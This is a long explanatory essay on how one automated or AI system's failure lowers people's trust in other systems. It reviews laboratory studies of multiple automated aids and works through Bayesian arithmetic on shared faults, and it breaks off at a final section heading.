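# How one AI system's failure spreads distrust to other AI systems

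## What it means for distrust to spread, and how much is justified

People who see one automated system fail often trust other automated systems less, even ones that have done nothing wrong. Researchers have looked for this pattern among operators who watch several warning devices at once, people who take advice from algorithms, and people who read about a chatbot's mistake. It is hard to judge because some of this distrust is sensible.

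Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant, A, how long she has to appeal a parking fine. It says 28 days, but the limit is 14, and she misses it. The following week she needs to know the deadline for disputing a card payment. Her bank's app offers an assistant, B, which comes from a different company and which she has never used. Should A's mistake make her more wary of B?

The other assistant's mistake may be evidence about B, even though B has made no mistake and she has never opened it. The two assistants may have learned from much the same text, so a weakness with deadlines in one could easily be a weakness in both. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the two are to share a fault, and she can estimate it with a little arithmetic. The arithmetic requires some terms first, because everyday talk of "trust" doesn't separate what she thinks of B from what she does with it.

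### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could be harmed. Later experimenters have adopted this definition. The agent can be a person or a machine. The risk of harm matters to the definition. If the woman had asked B her question out of curiosity, with no payment in dispute, she would have had nothing to lose and would hardly have needed to trust B.

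Reliance is how a person acts toward a system, such as whether she follows its answer, checks it, or doesn't use the system at all. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because other factors also affect what people do. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may not have time to switch it on. A customer may also use her bank's AI system despite distrusting it because the phone line has a forty-minute queue.

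Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn reliance into a number. They take only the cases in which the person and the AI would decide differently, since nobody can tell whom the person followed when the two agree. The reliance level is the probability that the person goes with the AI in those cases:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

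Someone who disagrees with an assistant on 50 questions and then switches to its answer on 30 of them has a reliance level of 0.6. The formula doesn't include what the person believes about the AI.

A study that measures only trust, or only reliance, can easily mislead. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on how people revise their opinion of an AI after feedback, distinguishes three ways this revision can fail. The reported belief may not change, it may change in the right direction but too little, or it may change while the person keeps using the AI exactly as before. The third failure matters for any claim about spreading distrust because people who rate B lower after A's failure may still use B just as much, in which case only their attitude has changed.

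Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See describe failures in both directions. With overtrust, people rely on automation beyond its capability. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, people reject useful automation, as operators in some paper mills did with their automated controllers. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on telling lay users about an AI model's limitations, adds that trust has to match reliability under the conditions those users actually meet. For example, an assistant's good record with essays does not justify trusting it with deadlines.

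Lee and See measure trust against the system's true capability. That is a hard standard for the woman, who has never used B and has no way to know whether it is excellent. It is fairer to ask whether her trust fits her evidence about B's reliability. Guo and colleagues raise a related objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They argue that this definition confuses forming a correct belief about how often the AI is right with choosing well given that belief. They instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. Someone who meets that benchmark will still sometimes accept a wrong answer.

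### Keeping separate accounts, or one

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, use the example of a car with several automated functions. If a driver sees the adaptive cruise control fail and loses trust in it alone, she shows component-specific trust. If she also loses trust in other functions, such as the lane-keeping assistance, she shows system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues count any such spread as system-wide, so a driver who trusts the lane-keeping slightly less is in the same class as one who no longer trusts any of the car's automated functions.

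Laboratory researchers use the term "pull-down effect" for cases where an unreliable aid lowers trust in a reliable one beside it. The reliable aid can also look better because the other is so poor, which is called a contrast effect.

The labels don't mean that one kind of trust is better than another. System-wide trust is often a failure to pay attention, but Lopez and colleagues describe a case in which a designer might want it. They imagine a processing plant whose subsystems work independently but must all function for the plant to run safely. The operator should stop using every subsystem once one becomes unreliable. The example is fair, though it concerns reliance more than trust. An operator can have complete confidence in a pump and still shut it down because the plant is unsafe without the valve next to it.

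### Distrust of the system that erred

Algorithm aversion, a much better-known finding, concerns the system that made the mistake. It is reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) demonstrated it in *Algorithm Aversion* with five studies of between 206 and 1,036 participants each.

In the opening study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted real MBA students' percentile ranks within their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each. Others made 15 predictions of their own with the same feedback, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

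The model predicted more accurately than people in every condition of every study. On the student task, people made 15 to 29 percent more error than the model; on another task, ranking US states by airline passengers, they made 90 to 97 percent more. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. In the first study, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.49. Watching a human make larger errors did little to reduce people's willingness to choose the human. Watching the model also made participants less likely to choose it over a stranger, so pride in their own work doesn't fully explain the effect.

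Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters perform, 610 saw the model do better. Even these participants tended to choose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allow this comparison, the difference could be due to chance (p = .111).

The model missed a student's true percentile by about 23 points on average, so anyone who had expected better was right to lose some confidence in it. The mistake was to base the bonus on a forecaster who was less accurate.

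None of these studies shows distrust spreading, because each used one model and participants judged it on its own errors. A test of spread would need a second model, from a different developer, that participants had not seen make mistakes.

General dislike of AI is also different from spreading distrust, since a person who never cared for AI will rate B low whether or not A failed. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people across two decades of consumer research. They found a small average aversion of d = −0.21 (d expresses a difference in standard deviations), which was close to zero in the most recent years. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 163 studies, found preferences in both directions. People favoured AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal touch (d = 0.27),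 and favoured humans otherwise (d = −0.50). Because attitudes to AI vary this much to begin with, a low rating of B is weak evidence that distrust has spread from A. A study of spread has to compare people who saw A fail with similar people who did not.

### How much doubt should pass from A to B

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one assistant in five is bad and the rest are good. A bad assistant gets 40 percent of questions wrong, and a good one gets 5 percent wrong. Before anything goes wrong, the woman should give A and B each a 0.2 chance of being bad.

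Suppose A now gives a wrong answer. Wrong answers from bad assistants make up 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of all answers, and wrong answers from good ones make up 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Two-thirds of wrong answers therefore come from bad assistants, so the probability that A is bad rises from 0.20 to 0.67. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence.

For B she needs one more number. Let s be the probability that B shares A's condition, so that B is bad if A is bad and good if A is good. With probability 1 − s there is no link, and B is an independent draw with the usual 0.2 chance of being bad. Then

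P(B bad) = 0.67s + 0.2(1 − s)

B's expected error rate is the average of its error rates under the two conditions, weighted by the probability of each condition. At s = 0.5, it is 0.43 × 40% + 0.57 × 5%, or about 20%. The last two columns of the table show how the expected error rate changes once B starts answering questions correctly.

| s | Chance that B is bad after A's error | B's expected error rate | After 5 correct answers from B | After 10 correct answers from B |
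|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 12% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 20% | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 28% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

If the two assistants have nothing in common, A's error should not change her opinion of B. If B is the same underlying model as A under another brand, s is close to 1, and the error counts against B nearly as much as against A. Component-specific trust is the right policy only when s = 0. At any higher value, some loss of trust in B is justified even before she has tried it.

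The formula also gives a way to check experimental results. B's chance of being bad rises by s times the rise in A's, so when people know nothing else about B, their trust in B should fall by about s times as much as their trust in A. Someone who loses half as much trust in B as in A is behaving as if s were one half. Someone who started with equal trust in both and ends up trusting B less than A is making a mistake, whatever the value of s. The check is only approximate because questionnaire ratings are not probabilities.

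A's earlier record also matters. If A had answered 20 questions correctly before its error, the chance that A is bad would be about 0.0002 even after the error, so the error would give almost no reason to trust B less.

The value of s should depend on the likelihood of a shared cause. Lee and See observe that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the whole profession. By the same reasoning, a bridge collapse justifies doubts about other engineers if engineering schools taught a wrong formula, but not if one engineer was drunk. Lee and See distinguish between what automation does (performance) and how it works (process). She learns more about B from an error that exposes a flaw in a process B is likely to use too. Researchers have measured how often different AI models fail on the same questions, so s need not be pure guesswork.

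Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment and call it common cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". A plant keeps more than one diesel generator for emergencies, but the spare is useless if whatever stopped one generator will also stop the other. Under plant operating rules published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when a generator fails, operators have 24 hours either to establish that the remaining one does not suffer from the same cause or to run a prescribed test on it. In a report for the NRC, Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues describe how analysts then enter the observed failure into a numerical risk model, adjusting the failure probability of the affected component and accounting for common cause failure.

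The rule is a good model of measured doubt. Operators continue to treat the working generator as usable, but only for a short time without further evidence. They can end the doubt by finding out whether the cause of the failure is shared, which amounts to learning s, or by checking how the working generator performs.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) hold people to a stricter standard in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They treat a complete reset of opinion between tasks as rational, and any carry-over as a bias. In their experiment, 240 people worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about pictures. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the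 start of the next.

That seems too strict, because a complete reset is right only if accuracy on one task does not help predict accuracy on the next (s = 0). These participants used a single assistant throughout and could not have known in advance that its accuracy on grammar would not predict its accuracy on travel planning, so carrying over a third of their belief may have been sensible. Without an independent figure for s, the experiment cannot distinguish sensible carry-over from bias.

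### B's own record

Once the woman starts using B, she has better evidence about B than A's failure. A bad assistant answers correctly 60 percent of the time and a good one 95 percent, so each correct answer from B multiplies the odds that B is bad (the chance that it is bad divided by the chance that it is good) by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Twenty correct answers in a row multiply the odds by 0.63^20, or about 0.0001. Even at s = 1, where the odds that B is bad start at 2 to 1, they fall to about 1 to 5,000.

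It takes far fewer than 20 correct answers to cancel A's failure. One error multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.05, or 8, and five correct answers more than undo that. So even if she was certain that A and B shared their condition, after five correct answers from B she should trust it slightly more than she would have trusted any unknown assistant before the parking fine.

People revise their beliefs more slowly than this. Biswas and colleagues found that, within a task, beliefs about the assistant moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. This need not contradict Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that participants readily gave up on the model, because they did not compare participants' choices or confidence with a Bayesian figure. If we roughly allow for slow learning by giving each of B's correct answers half its weight, 20 answers count as 10, and the odds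 that B is bad still fall by a factor of about 100. Slow learning can therefore explain wariness that lasts for a few answers, but it is a poor explanation for wariness that persists after a long run of correct ones.

The calculation assumes that she can tell when B is right. She will eventually find out whether B got a deadline right, but she may never know whether its advice about back pain was correct. The calculation also assumes that B's correct answers came on the sort of question that A got wrong, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a bad assistant errs on 40 percent of questions about deadlines but is as good as any other on everything else, and that deadlines make up one question in 20. Then 20 correct answers to the usual mix of questions multiply the odds that B is bad by only about 0.7, so A's failure still gives her reason to doubt B. She would do better to ask B about five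 deadlines she already knows, because five correct answers would cut the odds that B is bad to a tenth of what they were.

### From doubt to use

Whether she should use B depends on her alternatives. Suppose her own best guess at a deadline is wrong 25 percent of the time. At s = 0.5, B's expected error rate is 20 percent, so she should still take its answer over her own, even though she trusts it less than she would have a week earlier. At s = 1, the rate is 28 percent, so she should go with her own guess. Guo and colleagues measure misplaced reliance by the payoff it loses for a similar reason. When following the AI and following one's own judgment have about equally poor payoffs, it hardly matters how often a person does either.

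If she can choose only between A and B, she should switch to B after the parking fine. Before the fine, both assistants had an expected error rate of 12 percent. Afterwards A's is 28 percent, and B's is lower than that for any s below 1. A's failure has then lowered her trust in B while increasing her use of it, and a researcher who looked only at usage would report that her opinion of B had improved.

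Two tests therefore apply to any finding that distrust has spread. If people have watched B do well on the kind of task that A got wrong, lasting distrust of B because of A's failure is hard to justify, however similar the two systems are. Operators who watch a reliable aid work for an hour beside a faulty one have this kind of evidence. If people have no experience of B, as when someone reads about one chatbot's failure and then rates a chatbot she has never used, lower trust may be entirely reasonable. Anyone who calls it a bias has to show that it exceeds what the similarity between the systems warrants. Lee and See report something similar about trust between people, where a general readiness to trust matters most when there is little to go on and less as the relationship develops.

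## Laboratory experiments with several automated aids

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have had people in the laboratory supervise several automated aids of unequal reliability, first in a simulated factory and later with cockpit gauges and drones. In the factory, people distrusted only the machine that failed, but most of the later work found that distrust spread to the other aids.

### The pasteurisation plant

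Lee and Moray published the factory experiments in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, while the other two worked perfectly. According to Lopez and colleagues' summary, the faulty subsystem did not affect trust in the other two, so trust was component-specific.

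Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, followed operators of the same kind of plant over many trials. The effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. Whether operators used a controller depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in running the plant by hand. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in use of the three controllers. The standing bias matched the operator's general attitude to automation, so the model could distinguish a person who dislikes all automation from one who has lost trust in a particular controller.

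Lee's operators also more often checked the automation they distrusted. Muir and Moray found that monitoring fell as trust rose, and that operators who distrusted the automation preferred to do the job themselves. Where people look is therefore a useful sign of distrust. Someone who distrusts one of three controllers should look at that one more often than the others.

### Two gauges and a simulated flight

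In Keller and Rice's experiment, participants flew a simulated drone by pursuit tracking (keeping a marker on a moving target) while watching two gauges for signs of a system failure. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and participants could accept or ignore its output.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) tested 36 participants with two aids of differing reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the whole system's reliability, rather than judging each aid on its own record. The better-known journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), used aids that were 100, 85 or 75 percent reliable. It was the first to demonstrate the pull-down effect, in which people trust a perfect aid less when it is next to an unreliable one.

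If people assign a single reliability to the whole system, someone who averages a perfect aid and a 75 percent reliable one will treat both as 87.5 percent reliable. That underrates the perfect aid by 12.5 points and overrates the other by the same amount. Researchers named the effect after the drop in the better aid's rating, but overrating the worse aid could do more harm because it leads people to accept bad advice.

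People do not average quite so crudely. Lopez and colleagues describe the results of the gauge studies as a loss of trust in the unreliable aid and a smaller loss in the reliable ones. That is closer to what a statistician would do with two devices of similar make, which is to estimate each one's reliability partly from its own record and partly from the group's:

estimate = (n × own record + k × group average) / (n + k)

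Here n is the number of verdicts the person has seen from this aid, and k is the number of observations the group average is worth. If the aids have nothing in common, k is zero. If k is 10, the estimate for the perfect aid is about 94 percent after 10 correct verdicts and about 99 percent after 100. Some pull-down is therefore reasonable early in a session, but it should fade as the reliable aid's record grows.

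Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) later acknowledged weaknesses in the design in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*. The sample was small and came from one university. There were also only two gauges, so the unreliable aid made up half of the system, and it is more understandable to distrust a whole system when half of it is faulty.

### Four gauges, then eight

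Rice and Geels (2010) addressed the criticism about the number of aids by using four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also removed the flying task, so participants only had to monitor the gauges, and made the faulty aid miss problems instead of raising false alarms. They varied how much participants knew about the aids and how much feedback they received.

Distrust spread between aids even when participants had accurate and detailed information about each aid's reliability, according to *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (Winter, Rice and Reid). *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reported the same pattern with four gauges and aids that were either 70 or 100 percent reliable. Information and feedback improved overall performance, but how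 often participants agreed with the aids still suggested a largely system-wide strategy.

This result is the hardest in the gauge studies to explain. A person who knows that an aid is always right does not need to guess its reliability from the aid beside it, so k in the formula above should be zero. The spread also cannot come only from participants forgetting which aid made the errors, since the experimenters told them. Some participants may not have believed the experimenters, although feedback should have convinced them.

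Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark then used eight gauges. One aid was 70 percent reliable and the other seven were perfect, but the faulty aid still changed how participants treated the perfect ones. They published the work in a journal article, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), and there is also a conference paper, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013).

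If people judged each aid by the group's average reliability, one bad aid would matter less in a larger group. When one aid is 70 percent reliable and the rest are perfect, the average is 85 percent for two aids, 92.5 for four and 96.25 for eight. Someone who averages would therefore mark down each perfect aid by 15 points in a pair but by less than 4 in a group of eight. The effect still appeared with eight gauges, which suggests that people may give a bad aid more weight than a good one. However, Rice and colleagues note that the eight-gauge study also had a larger sample, which can detect a smaller effect.

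### How false alarms and misses spread

A warning aid can fail by signalling a problem that does not exist (a false alarm) or by not signalling a real one (a miss). The eight-gauge study compared the two by giving some participants a faulty aid that produced only false alarms and others one that produced only misses.

The comparison is based on a model by Meyer, which separates two responses to a warning device. Compliance is acting when the device signals a problem. Reliance, in the model's narrow sense, is carrying on as normal while the device is silent. The two kinds of error should weaken different responses. In an invented example, an aid checks 100 gauge readings, half of them with a real problem, and is wrong on 30.

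| The aid's errors | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 false alarms | 50 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| 30 misses | 20 of 20 | 50 of 80 |

People do not fully separate the effects of false alarms and misses, even with one device. False alarms should make operators slower to act on an alarm but leave them feeling safe during a silence, and misses should do the opposite. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms from a single aid made operators less willing both to act on an alarm and to carry on during a silence, while misses only made them less willing to carry on during a silence.

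The same imbalance appeared between aids in the eight-gauge study. Both kinds of error reduced trust in the perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more on both measures. After one gauge had raised false alarms, participants were less willing to act on alarms from the other gauges and less willing to leave those gauges alone when they were silent.

The loss of confidence in the aids' silence is hard to defend as an inference about shared faults. An aid set to signal at the slightest irregularity will raise many false alarms and miss very little. If the operator thinks all eight aids have the same setting, a false alarm from one is a reason to doubt the others' alarms and, if anything, to feel safer when they are quiet. Participants seem to have thought less of the aids in general, whatever kind of mistake they had seen.

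False alarms may also spread distrust further because people notice them more. A false alarm draws the operator's attention to a gauge that turns out to be normal, while a miss gives the operator no reason to look. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found that people overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. *Near-Perfect Automation* found a similar gap when failures were extremely rare. Its 73 participants monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made exactly one miss and one false alarm. Only 34 percent correctly identified the miss, compared with 67 percent for the false alarm.

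False alarms may spread more distrust than misses because people are less likely to notice misses, or because false alarms interrupt and annoy them. An experimenter could separate these explanations by announcing every error of both kinds as it happened. If the difference is mainly due to unnoticed misses, misses should then spread as much distrust as false alarms. If it is due to interruption and annoyance, false alarms should still spread more.

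### Where people look

The Foroughi experiment also measured attention with an eye tracker, to see whether people treat aids differently while working. Ninety-six participants supervised three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable, under both high and low workload.

Participants divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment. If each display handled the same number of events, the 70 percent display would have produced 60 percent of all the failures, the 85 percent display 30 percent and the 95 percent display 10 percent, so equal attention would have been a poor match. Participants' success at catching failures also stayed much the same across the three levels of reliability.

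Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people default to system-wide trust when they monitor several displays. The contrast with Lee's plant operators, who looked more often at the automation they distrusted, supports this conclusion. But every display in this task made errors, and no comparison group watched a good display alongside only good ones. The experiment therefore shows that people failed to discriminate between displays, but not that a bad display pulled down trust in a good one. People may also have scanned the displays evenly out of habit, since it is easy to look at three side-by-side displays in turn.

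*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports on an experiment in which 161 students each supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to their targets without help, and software labelled the vehicle in each photograph as friendly or enemy. Participants could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding, or accept the label without looking. For some participants, one drone's labels were right only 70 percent of the time. They were compared with a group for whom all four drones' labels were always right.

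Participants who received no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally, even when one was faulty, and checked their photographs about equally often. Similarly, participants in the Foroughi experiment paid no more attention to the 70 percent display than to the others. When participants received accuracy figures and feedback on the drones, their trust ratings came much closer to each drone's reliability, but their decisions improved only slightly.

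By the check in the previous section, people who lose as much trust in the reliable drones as in the faulty one are acting as if a fault in one guaranteed a fault in all. But some of the uninformed students may not have known which drones were reliable. Nobody told them when a label was wrong, so they could find out only by opening the photographs.

An earlier dissertation, *Moderators of Trust and Reliance across Multiple Decision Aids*, found that people could tell when an agent was performing well but still responded differently to a set of agents with mixed abilities than to a set with the same ability. This suggests that the difficulty is not simply one of perception.

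### What it costs

*The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation* (Bean, Rice and Keller, 2011) examined how system-wide trust affects performance in a flight simulation with subsystems of varying reliability. According to Lopez and colleagues, when people adopted system-wide trust, they did worse with every subsystem, reliable or not. Lopez and colleagues add that, across the wider literature, system-wide trust can make people respond more slowly, perform worse and check more often even when using the reliable subsystems.

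A faulty aid can make an operator less accurate by reducing trust in a perfect aid beside it. Every disagreement with the perfect aid is a mistake, so an operator who overrules it once in 20 verdicts gets 95 percent right instead of 100. Each unnecessary check also takes time. An operator who treats the faulty aid as average, meanwhile, will accept errors that closer attention would have caught.

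Some of the drop in performance may have nothing to do with trust. An operator who is busy correcting a bad gauge has less time for the good ones, and will be slower with them even if her opinion of them has not changed. How often people agree with a reliable aid is better evidence of distrust than their speed or overall score. Experimenters also cannot assign participants to trust the subsystems as a group or individually. Those who treated them as a group may have been paying less attention from the start, which would lower their scores on every subsystem.

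In a recent study of this kind, the master's thesis *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) concludes that unreliable automation may hinder trust, use and operator performance.

### Why the plant operators were different

The plant operators may have kept their trust separate because they had many trials in which to learn. Lee modelled each operator's trust as a series that changed from trial to trial, which takes many trials per person, and pull-down should fade over a long record. However, the participants in the Foroughi experiment spread their attention evenly from beginning to end. If experience were teaching them to tell the displays apart, they should have begun to look more at the worst one.

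Workload explains the spread of distrust less well. Keller and Rice's participants had to fly and monitor at once, so they may have had no attention left to judge each aid separately. But distrust still spread when Rice and Geels removed the flying task. Foroughi and colleagues found that high workload made people worse at catching failures, so workload does matter, but distrust can spread even when the operator isn't busy.

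The plant operators could also take over any subsystem by hand. Turning off one controller left the other two running, so operators had a practical reason to judge each controller separately. Participants with gauges could only accept or reject a series of verdicts. The smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues partly tests whether this difference matters, because its participants could set the lights in each room themselves. When a single voice assistant served all four rooms, a fault in one room changed trust in the automation of every room, but participants reduced their use only in the room with the fault. Being able to take over may therefore keep people's use of the aids separate without keeping their trust separate. Lee and Moray found separate trust as well, so this ability cannot fully explain their result.

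I would be wrong to leave out the work the machines did.

The controllers in a plant have different jobs, while the aids in the gauge studies all did the same job on similar gauges. Shaw describes pull-down as an effect on "functionally similar" agents, and observers have some reason to expect similar faults in agents that do similar jobs. This seems the most promising explanation, but it is also incomplete, because airline passengers in the survey by Winter and colleagues extended their distrust from oxygen masks to the landing gear, which does a very different job. However, they had no record of the landing gear's performance to judge it by.

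The plant and gauge experiments differ in all these ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Finding out would require an experiment in which the same operators supervise both similar and dissimilar aids, with session length and the option of manual control held constant.

### Students, pilots and a shared console

Unlike much other research on spreading distrust, the gauge studies can show that any lasting loss of trust in the reliable aid was a mistake. That aid was perfect, participants could see its performance, and in some conditions they knew its exact reliability. Stephen Rice is an author of all the gauge studies described here, so a quirk of one laboratory's method could have affected them all. However, Shaw's research with drones and Foroughi's with displays found similar effects using different tasks.

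The participants are a bigger worry because, as Winter and colleagues note, all three main gauge studies drew on people at a single university. Students in a short session have little to lose by treating eight gauges as one, but professionals may have learned to keep track of each instrument.

Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested whether one drone's error would reduce trust in the others, using 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). Each pilot flew six missions with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone made an error, which Mator and Piper describe as lagging behind the formation before correcting itself (*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*). The pilots rated the drones and chose one to strike a ground target. The faulty drone added to the pilots' mental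 workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the others.

This may show that expertise protects people from the pull-down effect, but the evidence is weak. A simple paired comparison of 13 people has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The error was also mild, because a drone that falls behind and catches up is much less worrying to a pilot than an aid that is wrong three times in ten. Lyons told Dolan that the finding needs replication with other samples and in other fields.

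Experiments with simple gauges could underestimate or overestimate how far distrust spreads between AI systems. People can check a gauge quickly, so they should easily learn that a particular aid is reliable. If distrust spreads even then, it may spread further when checking an answer takes an hour of work. But gauges also look alike and require the same response, which encourages people to treat them as a group.

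Putting every aid on one console also suggests that the aids are connected. Instruments in a real cockpit may share a power supply or a manufacturer, so a participant could reasonably start by assuming that these did too. Users of two AI assistants from different companies get no such cue. They also rarely see both assistants work on the same task, so they lack the ongoing comparison that made the spread of distrust in the gauge studies clearly a mistake.

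## Laboratory attempts to keep trust in each aid separate

If distrust spreads because people lose track of which aid failed, feedback on every aid should stop it. If it spreads because the aids look alike, giving each one its own colour or voice should help. If it spreads because a single session is too short to learn how reliable each aid is, practice should help. Researchers have tested feedback and appearance in controlled experiments, but the evidence for practice comes mainly from comparisons between studies.

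### Feedback on every aid

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, tested feedback in a drone task like the one in Shaw's report, where one of four drones often mislabelled its targets. Participants in the informed groups learned each drone's accuracy before they started and received feedback after each response.

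Feedback can help people tell a faulty drone from perfect ones without fully protecting their trust in the perfect ones. In a made-up example, people given feedback rate their trust in the faulty drone at 40 out of 100 and in each perfect drone at 85, so they can clearly tell the drones apart. But if people who supervise four perfect drones rate each of them at 95, the faulty drone has still lowered trust in each perfect drone by 10 points. An experimenter who had no group with only perfect drones would miss this loss.

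Walliser and colleagues report that feedback did not remove the loss of trust in the drone experiment. Participants who received feedback and had one faulty drone rated the other three as less trustworthy. They also checked more labels, spent longer looking at the photographs and identified targets less accurately.

The extra checking is odd because, although it took only a moment, anyone who believed the accuracy figures had no reason to check a perfect drone's photographs. The faulty drone should, if anything, have made the figures more believable, because it failed about as often as the experimenters had said it would. Perhaps participants found it tiring to treat four drones differently. They got the figures before the session, so for each photograph they had to notice which drone it came from and remember how accurate that drone was. Checking every photograph would avoid that work. If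 an experimenter displayed each drone's accuracy beside its label and people still checked the perfect ones, forgetting the figures could not be the reason.

The experiment also can't tell us whether the accuracy figures or the feedback did more good, because informed participants received both.

### Different colours, wings and names

In *Stereotypical of Us to Stereotype Them*, Kluck, Kohn and colleagues (2018) tried to make the drones easier to tell apart. According to Lopez and colleagues, half of the participants worked with four drones that looked similar, and the other half with drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust ratings and compliance pointed to system-wide trust in both groups. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people noticed the differences but still thought of each aircraft as just another drone.

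The participants may have had a better reason than that, because their task was to identify targets, and the shape of a drone's wings has little to do with how well it identifies them. Four drones of different colours could easily run the same recognition software, and then a fault in one would be evidence about the others. Shaw similarly points out that judging each drone separately is more accurate only if the drones really function differently.

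Real differences between aids may limit the spread of distrust more than visible ones. *Moderators of Trust and Reliance across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) reviews the earlier plant experiments, including Muir and Moray's (1996), in which distrust of one automated component spread to components related to it in structure, function or cause, but not indiscriminately over the whole system. A sensible observer would respond in roughly the same way, although Ross adds that some of the distrust fell on equipment that was working correctly.

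Giving drones different type names had no more effect than giving them different wings when Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested the names on fighter pilots. Mator and Piper explain that in some missions all four drones were of one type, SNAKE or LION, and in others there were two of each. The researchers also suggested to the pilots that the types had different capabilities. Dolan reports that none of this significantly affected the pilots' trust. Lyons told Dolan that the missions may not have given the pilots enough need for different types of drone. There was also little for the names to improve, because a faulty drone had not significantly reduced the pilots' trust in the others.

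### One voice or four

Giving each aid its own voice did change the result. Lopez and colleagues tested 87 undergraduates and analysed 82, dropping five with incomplete data. Each participant controlled the lights in a simulated four-room house through a mock phone app. Every trial set a random brightness for each room, and the participant could either move a slider or hand the room over to a voice assistant. In one group, a single assistant served all four rooms. In the other, each room had a different assistant with its own name and synthetic voice (Samantha, Moira, Fiona or Karen).

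The automation worked perfectly in all four rooms for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it failed 40 percent of the time in the living room and kept working perfectly in the other rooms. A spoken message reported the result for each room the participant had handed over to the automation. Participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after the first 12 trials and again at the end. The table gives the average ratings before and after the fault, and the share of trials in which participants handed over each room.

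| Room | Trust, one voice | Trust, four voices | Use, one voice | Use, four voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 | 35% → 28% | 35% → 22% |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 | 35% → 51% | 38% → 35% |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 | 34% → 52% | 36% → 35% |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 | 34% → 50% | 35% → 34% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room. With one voice, it fell there and rose in the other three rooms. Lopez and colleagues conclude that a single voice may have promoted trust in the system as a whole, while four voices may have promoted trust specific to each component.

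The ratings don't really support four voices as the better design. By the end, the three reliable rooms had never failed in 60 trials. People with one voice rated them at about 65 and people with four voices at about 42, so the one-voice group's ratings were closer to the rooms' actual reliability. More basically, the experiment could not show that four voices prevent a pull-down in trust, because the one-voice group showed none. The four voices seem instead to have prevented a justified rise in trust in the reliable rooms.

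### Why the reliable rooms gained trust

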